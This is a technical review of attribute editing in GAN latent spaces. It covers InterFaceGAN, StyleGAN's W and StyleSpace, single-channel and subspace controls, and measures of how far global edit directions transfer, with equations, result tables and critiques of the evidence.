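The directions for pose and smile are nearly at right angles to those for the other attributes, so the model predicts that editing either one will change little else. Age, gender and eyeglasses are entangled with one another. An edit that makes a face one standard deviation older should also move its gender score about half a standard deviation towards male.

The two columns agree well, which supports the linear model, although the cosine is a little further from zero in all ten pairs. One likely reason is that some of the variation in each score does not follow any single direction, which weakens the correlations. The agreement is weaker evidence about the faces themselves, because both columns depend on the same predictor. If the predictor tends to give higher age scores to men, the cosine and the correlation between age and gender will both be too high.

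### The training photographs as a cause of entanglement

Shen and colleagues attribute the three large values at least partly to CelebA-HQ, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. PGGAN learned to produce faces with the same statistics as those photographs, including this pattern.

The linear model shows why that would entangle the directions. The generator is trained to match the photographs, so if age and gender are correlated in the photographs, they should be correlated in the generated faces too. The generator's input is a standard normal code, whose components are uncorrelated, so in the model the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions. A generator that reproduced a correlation of 0.4 would therefore need directions with a cosine of 0.4. Even a GAN that imitated its photographs perfectly would have this entanglement, so better training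 would not remove it.

This account is plausible, but the 2019 paper does not test it directly. Its tables cover the generated faces and the directions, not the photographs, so readers cannot check whether the correlations in CelebA-HQ are of similar size. A biased predictor could also account for part of the pattern. A direct test would be to retrain the same GAN on photographs in which as many women as men are old and as many women as men wear glasses, then measure the angles with a predictor trained on similarly balanced data.

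Controlled experiments on a different kind of model show that correlations in the training data can cause entanglement. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) used Shapes3D, a set of artificial images of geometric objects that vary in six known ways. They varied how strongly floor colour and background colour were correlated, and trained a beta-VAE, the kind of variational autoencoder Higgins and colleagues had used, on each version of the dataset. Its DCI score held up well at low correlations but began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Because they set the correlation themselves and knew the true colours, neither a biased predictor nor an unnoticed difference between datasets can explain the result. The 0.5 threshold need not apply to PGGAN, however, and DCI tests single coordinates instead of directions.

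### Removing gender from the age direction

Entangled directions do not mean that an editor has to accept the side effects. The normal vector for age is the direction in which the age score rises fastest per unit of distance, but many other directions also raise it, and some of them leave gender alone. Shen and colleagues find one by projection, which they call conditional manipulation. They subtract from the age direction the part that points along the gender direction:

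$$n_{new}=n_{age}-(n_{age}^{T}n_{gender})\,n_{gender}$$

The measured cosine is 0.49, so the new direction is $n_{age}-0.49\,n_{gender}$. Its dot product with $n_{gender}$ is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so a step along it has no effect on the gender score. Its dot product with $n_{age}$ is 1 − 0.49² ≈ 0.76, so each unit of edit strength adds 0.76 standard deviations of age instead of 1.

Part of that loss arises only because the subtraction shortens the vector. The new direction has length √0.76 ≈ 0.87, and stretching it back to length 1 raises the effect on age to 0.76 / 0.87 ≈ 0.87. An editor must therefore move about 15% further through the latent space to get the original amount of ageing. That extra distance is small given that the subtraction removes a side effect half as large as the edit itself, but it grows steeply as two directions approach each other. At a cosine of 0.9 the rescaled effect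 would be only 0.44, and at 1 the subtraction would remove the whole vector.

To add glasses without changing age or gender, Shen and colleagues remove the part of the glasses direction that lies in the plane containing the age and gender directions. Subtracting the age and gender parts separately would remove their common part twice, because the two directions overlap. The cosines in the table above give the following predicted changes, in standard deviations, at edit strength 1 and before any rescaling.

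| Direction used | Eyeglasses | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original glasses direction | +1.00 | +0.38 | +0.52 |
| Age and gender parts subtracted separately | +0.59 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Part in the age–gender plane removed | +0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The separate subtractions overcorrect, so the edit would make the face younger and more feminine. The correct projection keeps 0.71 of the effect on glasses, or 0.84 after rescaling.

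These figures follow from the linear model. The evidence that the method works on real PGGAN output is a few example pictures. In one, the original age direction makes the face male as it ages, while the projected direction ages it and largely preserves its apparent gender. In another, the original glasses direction also changes age and gender, while the projected one adds glasses without changing either. Shen and colleagues do not report how often projection succeeds, or how much the gender score still changes in the edited images.

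Projection can protect only attributes that have a trained classifier. If the age direction also shortens the hair, subtracting the gender direction might reduce that effect, but it isn't guaranteed to. The method also relies on the angle between two directions as a sign of entanglement, which isn't always reliable. In StyleGAN's W space, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so projection would have subtracted almost nothing.

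### Recovering correlated concepts without labels

InterFaceGAN relies on labels to distinguish age from gender. Correlated attributes are harder to separate without labels, and Leemann and colleagues worked out when methods that use no labels are guaranteed to succeed. In their setting, a list of true components c, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, produces an image. An encoder then turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers e = Dc, where D is an unknown matrix that mixes the components. The aim is to find a matrix M that undoes the mixing, so that Me gives back the original components, apart from their order and scale.

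Principal component analysis is guaranteed to do this only if the components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the embedding. Independent component analysis works with any angles, but the components must be statistically independent and at most one can be normally distributed. Correlated attributes such as age and gender violate both sets of conditions.

Leemann and colleagues proved that other conditions can replace independence. Their methods use how each component changes the picture rather than how often two components occur together. Let $J_g$ be the table of derivatives that records how much each pixel responds to a tiny change in each component. Under the stricter condition, no pixel in a given image responds to more than one component, as when one component changes a bird's wings and another its head. The looser condition allows the affected pixels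 to overlap, but requires the columns of $J_g$ to be at right angles to one another and the relative sizes of the effects to vary. Both results hold however strongly the components are correlated.

They checked the theory on two artificial datasets for which they could calculate the derivatives exactly. In the first, three bars change shade and a fourth moves up and down, so the components affect separate pixels. The method based on separate pixels reached a perfect DCI score of 1.00, while the method based on right angles scored 0.24 because the effects were all of equal size. The second dataset has a single bar that changes in colour, width and position, so the affected pixels overlap. On this dataset, the method based on separate pixels scored 0.26 and the method based on right angles scored 1.00.

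The methods also helped when the conditions did not hold exactly. On Shapes3D, Leemann and colleagues trained four types of variational autoencoder with three pairs of correlated components. In eleven of the twelve combinations, one of their two methods had the highest DCI score. For the beta-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, the separate-pixels method raised the score from 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for independent component analysis and 0.26 for principal component analysis. The separate-pixels method was also the better of the two on average, although Shapes3D violates its assumption.

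So correlation in the training data does not by itself make two concepts impossible to tell apart. It is less clear whether faces meet the theory's conditions. Glasses and a smile mostly affect different pixels, but age and gender both alter skin, hair and jaw shape, and they are two of the attributes that PGGAN entangles most. The theory is also about encoders. It gives conditions for reading a concept correctly from the embedding of an existing picture, while editing with a GAN requires knowing how the generator's output changes when the code moves. Applying the result to PGGAN would require a further argument that directions for reading an attribute can be turned into directions for changing it.

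### How far the directions transfer

The accuracies on random faces are InterFaceGAN's main quantitative evidence on transfer. They show that one direction per attribute is informative across the whole latent space, including for codes that were not used to train the SVM. But they measure how well a code's position predicts the attribute, whereas the transfer criterion concerns what happens when an editor changes that position.

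For a standard normal code, a mathematical result known as Stein's lemma connects the two. If the score s varies smoothly with the code, then

$$E\left[n^{T}\nabla s(z)\right]=\operatorname{Cov}\left(s(z),\,n^{T}z\right)$$

The left side is the average change in the score, over all faces, per unit of distance for a very small step along n. The right side measures how strongly the score rises with position along n among random faces. If old faces tend to lie on one side of the boundary, a small step towards that side must raise the age score on average, so the separability results are relevant to editing too.

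They still don't show that the effect is similar from face to face, which the transfer criterion also requires. The lemma applies only to very small steps, but a visible edit needs a large one. Checking both points would require a test that applies a fixed, large step to held-out codes.

The 2019 paper shows the effect of edits in pictures instead. For all five attributes, moving along the direction changes the chosen faces in the expected way, and moving backwards reverses the change. The pose edit is smooth, although the SVM learned only to separate left from right. It can also turn a head into profile, even though the training photographs include few such views. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and trained an SVM to find a "quality" direction. Moving along it gradually repairs the faulty images shown. The pictures show that the edits can work on several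 faces, but not how often they fail.

A code can be moved only so far before the face stops looking like the original person. In Shen and colleagues' example of a gender edit, this happens once the code is more than about 5 units from the boundary. They argue that this does not count against their account of the latent space. A code's distance from the boundary follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, and PGGAN had practically no training on such codes.

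The argument is reasonable, and most edits don't need to move the code that far. Moving a face from one standard deviation on the female side to one on the male side takes a step of 2. But identity might fade gradually well before the code reaches 5, and the linear model can't predict this because it has no score for identity. The 2019 paper checks identity only by eye. A longer journal version from 2020 adds a quantitative analysis of face identity.

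Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which finds a code whose generated image matches the photograph. Shen and colleagues tried two methods on PGGAN, one that optimises the code for each photograph and one that trains a separate encoder, and both gave poor matches. For a photograph of an East Asian person, for example, the generator tended to produce a Western face. The age and gender directions still worked on these faces, even though they did not show the right person. StyleGAN reproduced the photographs much better, as did LIA, a model whose encoder and generator are trained together. Shen and colleagues found new directions in LIA by the same method and used them to edit attributes such as age and pose.

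## StyleGAN's latent spaces and control by single channels

PGGAN feeds its random code only into the generator's first layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It uses a small eight-layer network to convert the random code z into another list of 512 numbers, w. The generator instead starts from an array of learned values that is the same for every picture, and w adjusts the output at each of its 18 layers.

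A layer's output consists of channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. For channel i, a learned formula turns w into a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$, and the layer applies

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i,y)=y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+y_{b,i}$$

where $x_i$ is the grid and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The subtraction and division erase the channel's previous overall level and contrast, and the scale and offset then set new ones. Karras and colleagues call these settings styles. Each layer resets them, so a style directly controls only one layer's processing. In their pictures, copying the styles of the coarsest layers from one face to another carries over pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while copying those of the finest layers mainly carries over the colours.

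StyleGAN2, a 2019 revision, drops the offset and keeps one scale per channel. It has four latent spaces in which a user can edit a 1024 × 1024-pixel image.

| Space | What a point in it specifies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random input | 512 |
| W | The learned code that goes to every layer | 512 |
| W+ | A separate W code for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | One style parameter for each channel | 9,088 |

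### Why W can be less entangled than Z

Codes in Z follow a fixed normal distribution, and the generator must produce each combination of attributes about as often as it occurs in the training photographs. Karras and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a training set that has no long-haired men, which leaves one corner empty on a chart of masculinity against hair length. A normal distribution has no empty corner, so the generator has to spread the remaining combinations over the whole of Z. This bends the lines of equal hair length, so a straight step towards masculinity also changes hair length. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping from z to w can leave a corner of W empty, and both attributes can then vary along straight lines.

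The linear model of attribute scores from the InterFaceGAN experiments leads to the same conclusion for correlated attributes. If the codes have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance of two scores is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_i,s_j)=\lambda_i\lambda_j\,n_i^{T}\Sigma\,n_j$$

In Z, the covariance matrix Σ is the identity, so the directions for two correlated attributes can't be at right angles. In W, Σ can take other forms, so two directions at right angles can have correlated scores. StyleGAN could therefore generate older people with glasses as often as they appear in the photographs, even if moving along its age direction doesn't add glasses.

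This argument shows only that W can be less entangled. Karras and colleagues hypothesize that training also pushes it that way, because realistic images should be easier to generate from separated attributes. Even a good hair-length direction may not transfer to every image, because moving a short-haired man along it may lead into the empty corner, where the generator had no training.

### An age direction that brings eyeglasses with it

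Shen and colleagues applied InterFaceGAN to both Z and W in the original StyleGAN. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, added measurements on a model trained on FFHQ, a more varied set of face photographs than CelebA-HQ. Near an attribute's boundary, edits in the two spaces looked much alike. Over longer distances, a pose edit in Z also changed skin colour, and an age edit changed hair length and face shape, while the same edits in W largely avoided these effects.

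The journal version also used a face-recognition network to measure the change in identity, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less similar.

| Edited attribute | Identity change in Z | Identity change in W |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Edits in W preserve identity better for every attribute except pose. An isolation test should hold the size of the target change fixed, and this comparison does not, so some of the difference may come from edit strength.

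The 2020 paper also examined where entanglement comes from by applying the attribute predictor to the training photographs. The correlations were very close to those in PGGAN's generated faces, which supports the view that the GAN learned them from the data, although the same predictor scored both sets. In StyleGAN's W, nearly all the attribute directions are at right angles even though the attributes are correlated in the photographs, as the covariance formula allows.

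In W, the directions for age and eyeglasses are almost at right angles, but moving a face along the age direction still affects its eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 generated faces and scored them again. Moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03, but it raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Projection cannot fix this, because it only makes the two directions perpendicular, which they almost are already.

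The angle compares two classifiers' directions, while the side effect depends on how the picture responds. For a small step, the change in the glasses score is

$$\Delta s_{glasses}\approx\alpha\,n_{age}^{T}\nabla s_{glasses}(w)$$

where the gradient $\nabla s_{glasses}$ is the direction in which the glasses score rises fastest. The angle between the classifiers' directions predicts this change only if the glasses classifier's direction matches the gradient. In W it need not, because the classifier's boundary also depends on where the codes happen to lie. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the age direction is (1, 0) and the classifier's glasses direction is (0, 1), but that the glasses score really rises fastest along (0.35, 0.94). The two directions are at right angles, yet each unit step in age raises the glasses score by 0.35 units.

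In this example, only subtracting the gradient's part, not the classifier's, would remove the side effect. Real gradients can differ from face to face, so the correction might have to differ too. Shen and colleagues suspect that their linear boundaries are inaccurate in W and propose a non-linear classifier. Their earlier paper suggested a different explanation, that StyleGAN had learned age and glasses together as one style. The measurements are compatible with both explanations.

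Results from PGGAN give another reason not to rely on the angle between two directions. The angle is the same whichever attribute the editor changes, but the side effects differed. Ageing a face barely changed its glasses score, whereas adding glasses raised its age score considerably.

Editing only some layers may be a better way to separate age from glasses. When Shen and colleagues applied the glasses direction to layers 4 to 7 of StyleGAN, counting from 0, the glasses score hardly changed. Applying the age direction still raised the age score, by 0.23 for layers 4 and 5 and by 0.19 for layers 6 and 7. An age edit confined to those layers might therefore avoid adding glasses, but the published layer scores cover only the target attribute, so they don't show whether it does.

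### From W to single channels

The finest version of this idea is to change one channel in one layer, which has to be done directly in S because W does not allow it. The style parameters are s = Aw + b, where A and b are fixed after training, so a step n in W changes them by An, which usually alters channels in every layer. All the changes that steps in W can produce lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, while S has 9,088.

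Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman tested whether single channels make good controls. They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and scored each with 40 classifiers trained on the CelebA attributes. They dropped nine attributes that were too rare or too common among the faces. For each of the other 31, they kept the faces with the highest and lowest 2% of scores, then trained the DCI predictors on half of these faces and tested them on the other half.

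| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S are almost equally informative, as expected, because the generator computes S from w. But attributes line up better with single coordinates in S. S also scored higher than W+ in a separate test with 25 attributes, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness. These scores cover only clear cases of each attribute, and DCI involves no edits, so the researchers also ran editing experiments.

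Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman searched for channels that affect a particular part of the picture. For each of 1,000 generated images, they computed where the picture responds most to a small change in the channel, and compared that area with regions such as hair or mouth that a segmentation network had marked. A channel counted as local if the same region matched best in most images and at least twice as often as any other. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on image features (31%) were local, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms. The face model's other 3,040 style parameters, which control the conversion to colour, had no local effects.

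Some of these controls are very fine, with separate channels for whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. But a local channel does not always have an effect that people can name. For each region of the face, the researchers judged between four and ten of the ten most local channels to be meaningful.

The other search starts from examples of an attribute. It first expresses each example's style parameters as distances from the average face, in standard deviations. If $\mu_u^e$ is the mean distance for channel u over the examples and $\sigma_u^e$ its standard deviation, the channel's relevance is

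$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

Suppose that two channels are both 3 units above average in grey-haired faces, but the first has a spread of 0.5 and the second a spread of 2. Their relevance scores are 6 and 1.5. The first scores higher because it has nearly the same unusual value in every grey-haired face, however else the faces differ.

The researchers tried this on 26 attributes, using 1,000 strong examples of each and checking the 30 top-ranked channels by eye. They found at least one single-channel control for 16 attributes, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel worked. In tests on smile, sideburns and grey hair, a search using just 20 examples ranked a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided it was limited to channels local to the right region. InterFaceGAN used 20,000 examples for each direction.

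The count of 16 is slightly high, because the paper's list marks the earring channel as entangled with gender. The ten failures include high cheekbones, chubbiness and youth. No channel controls youth alone, but wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses have separate channels. Age may therefore be several attributes that usually occur together in the training photographs. If so, the age direction in W adds glasses because it changes several of these attributes at once, and an editor using S can choose which ones to change.

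### Side effects and transfer of single channels

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman compared their single channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. When the edits changed the target attribute by the same amount, the single channels had the lowest mean and maximum Attribute Dependency for all three attributes at every edit strength tested. They also changed identity less. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. In its pictures, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit turns the face into a different person's, and GANSpace's grey-hair edit ages the rest of the face.

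This is good evidence for isolation, but it covers only three attributes, each with a suitable channel. The comparison was limited to attributes for which all three methods had a control, so it doesn't measure how well the ten attributes without a suitable channel can be edited.

The experiments also support transfer, since one channel can produce the attribute cleanly on many new faces. A single channel is a global control, and the comparison applied each one to thousands of faces with average to mildly low levels of the attribute. These faces were therefore not among the strong examples used to find the channel. But the edit strength was tuned for each face, so the comparison does not show that one setting has the same effect on all of them.

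Real photographs are a harder test because they first require inversion. When the researchers optimised all the parameters in S freely, they got the closest match but the worst edits, with obvious artefacts. Optimising in W gave a poorer match but more natural edits. The extra freedom in S can produce combinations of styles that never occur in generated faces, where a channel's usual effect may not hold. The researchers got usable results by training an encoder to estimate the style parameters and then optimising for only 50 steps. The edits worked on FFHQ photographs that the encoder was not trained on, and on photographs from CelebA-HQ, which was not used to train either the encoder or the GAN. The evidence for these results consists of selected pictures.

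### Groups of channels

A single channel can be too weak. For example, it may add a goatee to only part of the chin because it is active only there. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with control units, each consisting of a few channels in one layer and the feature maps they act on. They take a direction from another method and set it to zero for every channel that does not mainly affect the target region. They then adjust the styles of the preceding layer, using one optimised set for all images, so that the remaining channels become active across the whole region and inactive outside it.

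They tested the method on 3,000 generated faces, with a target change of one standard deviation.

| Attribute | Control | Success rate | Region purity | Mean-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | InterFaceGAN direction in W | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Bangs | Single channel | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Bangs | Control unit | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Bushy eyebrows | InterFaceGAN direction in W | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
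| Bushy eyebrows | Single channel | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Control unit | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Black hair | InterFaceGAN direction in W | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Black hair | Single channel | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Black hair | Control unit | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Single channels usually isolate the target attribute better but edit it less successfully, and for bangs they have no advantage in mean-AD. Control units recover most of the lost success and have the fewest side effects for all three attributes. However, their mean-AD is only slightly better than that of single channels for eyebrows and black hair, and the method directly optimises for activity inside the target region, which should help its region purity. It also covers only local attributes, as Wang and colleagues left age and pose for later work.

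Naveh and Hel-Or (2022) addressed such global attributes in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*. Their method works in W+, despite the title. It gives each attribute a subspace of several directions that an editor can combine, so one age edit may turn the hair grey while another adds wrinkles. Training pushes the subspaces for different attributes to be at right angles to each other. It also swaps one attribute's part of the code between faces and penalises the model unless that attribute changes and the others stay the same.

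To test isolation, they requested random, unrelated changes in five attributes on 1,000 faces and measured how strongly the actual changes were correlated. With perfect isolation, the correlations should be close to zero. The comparison included SeFa, which derives directions from the generator's weights without labels, and StyleFlow, which learns curved paths instead of straight directions.

| Method | Pose and smile | Age and gender | Age and glasses |
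|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 0.150 | 0.533 | 0.367 |
| InterFaceGAN | 0.098 | 0.565 | 0.600 |
| StyleFlow | 0.113 | 0.581 | 0.494 |
| Subspaces | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.363 |

The subspaces have the lowest correlation in each column, but for age and glasses they barely improve on SeFa. Training without the right-angle requirement raised gender's average correlation with the other attributes from 0.167 to 0.283, so the requirement helps. Even with it, age and glasses have a correlation of 0.363, so Naveh and Hel-Or's claim that changes within one subspace by definition do not affect the others is true of the coordinates but not of the attributes in the picture. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, because the classifiers that measured the changes had guided its training.

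### Text-guided edits with side effects

*Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* (PPE), a 2022 method for StyleGAN2, is designed to keep text-guided edits from changing attributes the user did not mention. It uses a language model to predict which attributes are likely to accompany the requested one, then penalises changes in those attributes while training a network to produce the edit.

Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, found that PPE still had marked side effects. They used it to add bangs to photographs of men, which is hard because most people with bangs in the training data are women. In the example they show, the edited man has bangs but also appears to wear makeup, and his face looks more like a different person's. The same edit on a woman made her existing makeup heavier.

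PPE works in W+ and changes the codes for all 18 layers. The proposed fix keeps PPE's changes to layers 4 to 7, which Shabrina and colleagues associate with hairstyle, and sets its changes to the other layers to zero. In their example, the man then gets bangs without visible makeup and still looks like himself.

Their numbers provide little evidence of isolation. They report that changes in the "gender" and "makeup" layers fell to nearly zero, but the method switches those layers off. The overall size of the change to the code also fell, from 23.1 to 13.2, so the repaired edit may look cleaner partly because it is weaker. A fair test would compare the original and repaired edits at the same amount of bangs and score makeup, gender and identity in the pictures themselves.

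Layers 4 to 7 control more than hair. In the original StyleGAN, which also has 18 layers, Shen and colleagues raised the smile score by 0.24 through layers 4 and 5 alone, and changed the age score through all four. If StyleGAN2's layers have similar roles, restricting the edit to layers 4 to 7 could keep makeup off the man's face but still change his expression or apparent age.

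## Whether one direction works across StyleGAN2's latent space

InterFaceGAN and GANSpace apply one direction to every image, which works well only if the latent space has a similar layout everywhere. If the space bends, a direction that opens the mouth on one face may move another face's code to values the generator never received in training. Local Basis (2021) instead computes new directions for each image. The Local Basis paper also uses these directions to measure how much StyleGAN2's W space bends.

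### Directions from the Jacobian

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, set out the construction. Let f be the network that computes w from z. Close to any particular z, it behaves almost like a matrix. That matrix is the Jacobian J, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which $w_i$ changes with $z_j$. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds pairs of unit vectors for which

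$$J u_i = \sigma_i v_i$$

A small step along $u_i$ in Z moves the code along $v_i$ in W, $\sigma_i$ times as far. The vectors $v_i$ are singular vectors of J and lie at right angles to one another. Local Basis uses them as the directions for that image, in order from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. The first k span the tangent space, the flat k-dimensional space that best fits the codes around w.

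An invented network with two inputs and two outputs shows how these directions can change from place to place:

$$f(z_1,z_2)=(3z_1,\;1.5z_1^2+0.1z_2),\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3z_1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second input has little influence, so the codes lie close to a parabola. At z = (0, 0), the main singular vector is (1, 0), with $\sigma_1$ = 3, and the other singular value is only 0.1. If we keep only the main vector, the tangent space is a horizontal line. At z = (1, 0), the code is (3, 1.5) and the main singular vector is about (0.71, 0.71), so the tangent line rises at 45 degrees.

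Suppose an editor moves the second point 1.41 units along the horizontal direction found at the first point. The new code is (4.41, 1.5), which the network could produce only if $z_2$ were about −17.5, a value that a standard normal input practically never takes. A step of the same length along the local direction gives (4, 2.5), which needs a $z_2$ of about −1.7.

In StyleGAN2's W, the singular values also shrink quickly, and the 150th is about 0.005 times the first. Choi and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to separate the large values from the noise. For one face, the test kept 44 of the 512 directions, although the number depends on a threshold the user sets.

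The calculation finds the directions in which codes vary most without using any images, and it doesn't guarantee that each direction changes a single attribute. Choi and colleagues checked that later directions generally change the image less, but a person still has to look at the results and name the directions, as with GANSpace.

### Image quality along local and global directions

The Local Basis paper moved StyleGAN2 faces up to 12 units along the first ten directions from each of three methods: GANSpace, SeFa and Local Basis. Faces often broke down along the global directions from GANSpace and SeFa, but were more stable along the Local Basis directions. Collapses were rare when the direction was recomputed after each short step so that the path could follow the bends in W.

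They also found a GANSpace direction that added glasses and raised the head, while the most similar Local Basis direction did not combine the two changes. A straight step along StyleCLIP's global direction for "old" only added wrinkles before the face became distorted. A path of short local steps, each chosen for its similarity to the StyleCLIP direction, produced varied, convincing older faces. This evidence consists of pictures, and the comparisons fix the step length, not the amount of change in the target attribute.

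### How far W is warped

To measure the bending, the developers compared the tangent spaces at different codes. For two spaces of dimension k, one first finds the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other, then repeats the search at right angles to the vectors already chosen. This gives k principal angles, and the geodesic distance combines them:

$$d_{geo}=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_k^2}$$

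The two-dimensional example has a single angle of 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians, so the distance is 0.79. The developers also used the projection distance, which is the sine of only the largest angle. By that measure, two 50-dimensional spaces that share 49 dimensions can be as far apart as two that share none.

In a comparison of 1,000 pairs of codes in the W space of StyleGAN2's face model, codes whose inputs were only 0.1 apart in Z had similar tangent spaces. Codes from unrelated inputs had tangent spaces that were much further apart. This difference is the main evidence that W is warped globally.

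The tangent spaces of unrelated codes were also closer together than randomly chosen subspaces on both distances, so they had some orientation in common. The subspace spanned by GANSpace's directions was closer to a typical tangent space than two unrelated tangent spaces were to each other, but much further from it than the tangent space of a nearby code. The developers plotted these distances but did not tabulate them. They concluded that global directions are bound to have limited success in W.

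The distances show that W bends, but not how much this matters for editing, because they give all k directions equal weight even though some barely change the image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured changes in the image instead and got a more favourable result for global directions. At each of many codes, they used a perceptual distance to compute how fast the image changes in every direction. They then took the directions from one code, measured the rates of change along them at another, and compared these with the rates along the second code's own directions. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation for the two StyleGAN versions was 0.87–0.89 in W and 0.64–0.73 in Z.

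So a direction that changes the picture strongly at one code usually does so at another, and W is more consistent than Z. But the correlation measures only the size of the change, so it could be high even if a direction altered the smile on one face and the pose on another. The rates of change in the GANs that Wang and Ponce studied also span 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between strong directions and those with almost no effect.

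The two results are compatible because Local Basis describes which codes the first network produces, while Wang and Ponce describe how the generator responds to a code. A global direction could therefore change most faces in a similar way over a short distance, but over a long distance lead to codes that the first network rarely produces. This is consistent with the collapse of faces on long paths.

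### The Distortion score

Choi and colleagues turned the comparison of tangent spaces into a score for a whole latent space. Distortion is the average distance between tangent spaces at unrelated codes, divided by the average distance at neighbouring codes:

$$D=\frac{I_{rand}}{I_{local}}$$

They use the geodesic distance, adjusted for the number of dimensions. If one set of directions suited the whole space, the tangent spaces would overlap everywhere and D would be low. Computing D requires no attribute labels. But because D is a ratio, it can also fall when neighbouring tangent spaces become less alike. With an $I_{rand}$ of 0.8, raising $I_{local}$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers D from 4 to 2, although unrelated tangent spaces are no more alike.

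The output of each of the eight layers in f is a possible latent space, and the last of these is W. Choi and colleagues found the lowest Distortion in layers 7 and 8 in all the StyleGAN models they tested. In StyleGAN2's face model, layer 7 had the lowest score and layer 3 the highest. When they moved a face along two GANSpace directions at once, artefacts appeared in layer 3 and in W, but not in layer 7. In another example, opening the mouth also lengthened the nose in W but not in layer 7. W may therefore not be the best of these spaces for global directions, although most editors use it.

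Choi and colleagues tested the Distortion score against image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. For each layer, they moved 50,000 images along the first GANSpace direction and along the first Local Basis direction, then took the difference in FID. This difference shows how much quality an edit loses by using a global direction. Its correlation with Distortion was 0.98 for a model of cats, 0.81 for a variant of StyleGAN2 trained on faces, and 0.70 for the usual face model. Each correlation uses at most eight layers, too few for 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level.

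Distortion correlated less consistently with the labelled DCI score. The correlation was strongly negative, as it should be, in the original StyleGAN and in the StyleGAN2 variant, but only moderate in the usual StyleGAN2. *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports a value of −0.91 for the variant. In the usual StyleGAN2, layers with high Distortion had low DCI scores, but the scores of layers with low Distortion varied.

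Choi and colleagues explain that Distortion compares subspaces, while DCI depends on the axes within them. If every tangent space were the same plane, Distortion would be as low as possible, but an axis that mixes smile and age would still score badly on DCI. The same limit applies to transfer, since the vector for a smile could point in different directions within that plane for Anna and Boris. A low Distortion score therefore allows for good global directions but doesn't show that they exist.

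### Averaging the local directions

If W bends but keeps some common orientation, the best global directions might be an average of the local ones. In the Fréchet-mean paper, Choi and colleagues compute such an average in two stages. The mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance to them, and a Fréchet mean applies the same rule to other objects, such as subspaces. For the lines at 0 and 45 degrees in the two-dimensional example, the Fréchet mean is the line at 22.5 degrees.

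The first stage gives the tangent spaces at 1,000 codes the same number of dimensions, then finds their mean. This mean is a subspace, and the second stage chooses directions within it. It projects each code's local directions onto the subspace and finds the set of perpendicular axes that best represents them all. Users can also apply the second stage alone to the subspace from an older method, which is labeled "refined" in the comparison below.

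| Directions in StyleGAN2's W | FID after editing | DCI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet mean | 7.49 | 0.350 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace, refined | 8.63 | 0.336 |
| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa, refined | 7.89 | 0.337 |

The Fréchet directions score best on both measures, but the gains in DCI are modest. About two-thirds of the DCI improvement over GANSpace comes from refinement, which means choosing better axes within GANSpace's own subspace. Part of GANSpace's weakness is therefore its choice of axes, which would be a problem even if W were not curved. For FID, refinement closes only about a fifth of the gap between GANSpace and the Fréchet directions, but nine-tenths of the gap for SeFa.

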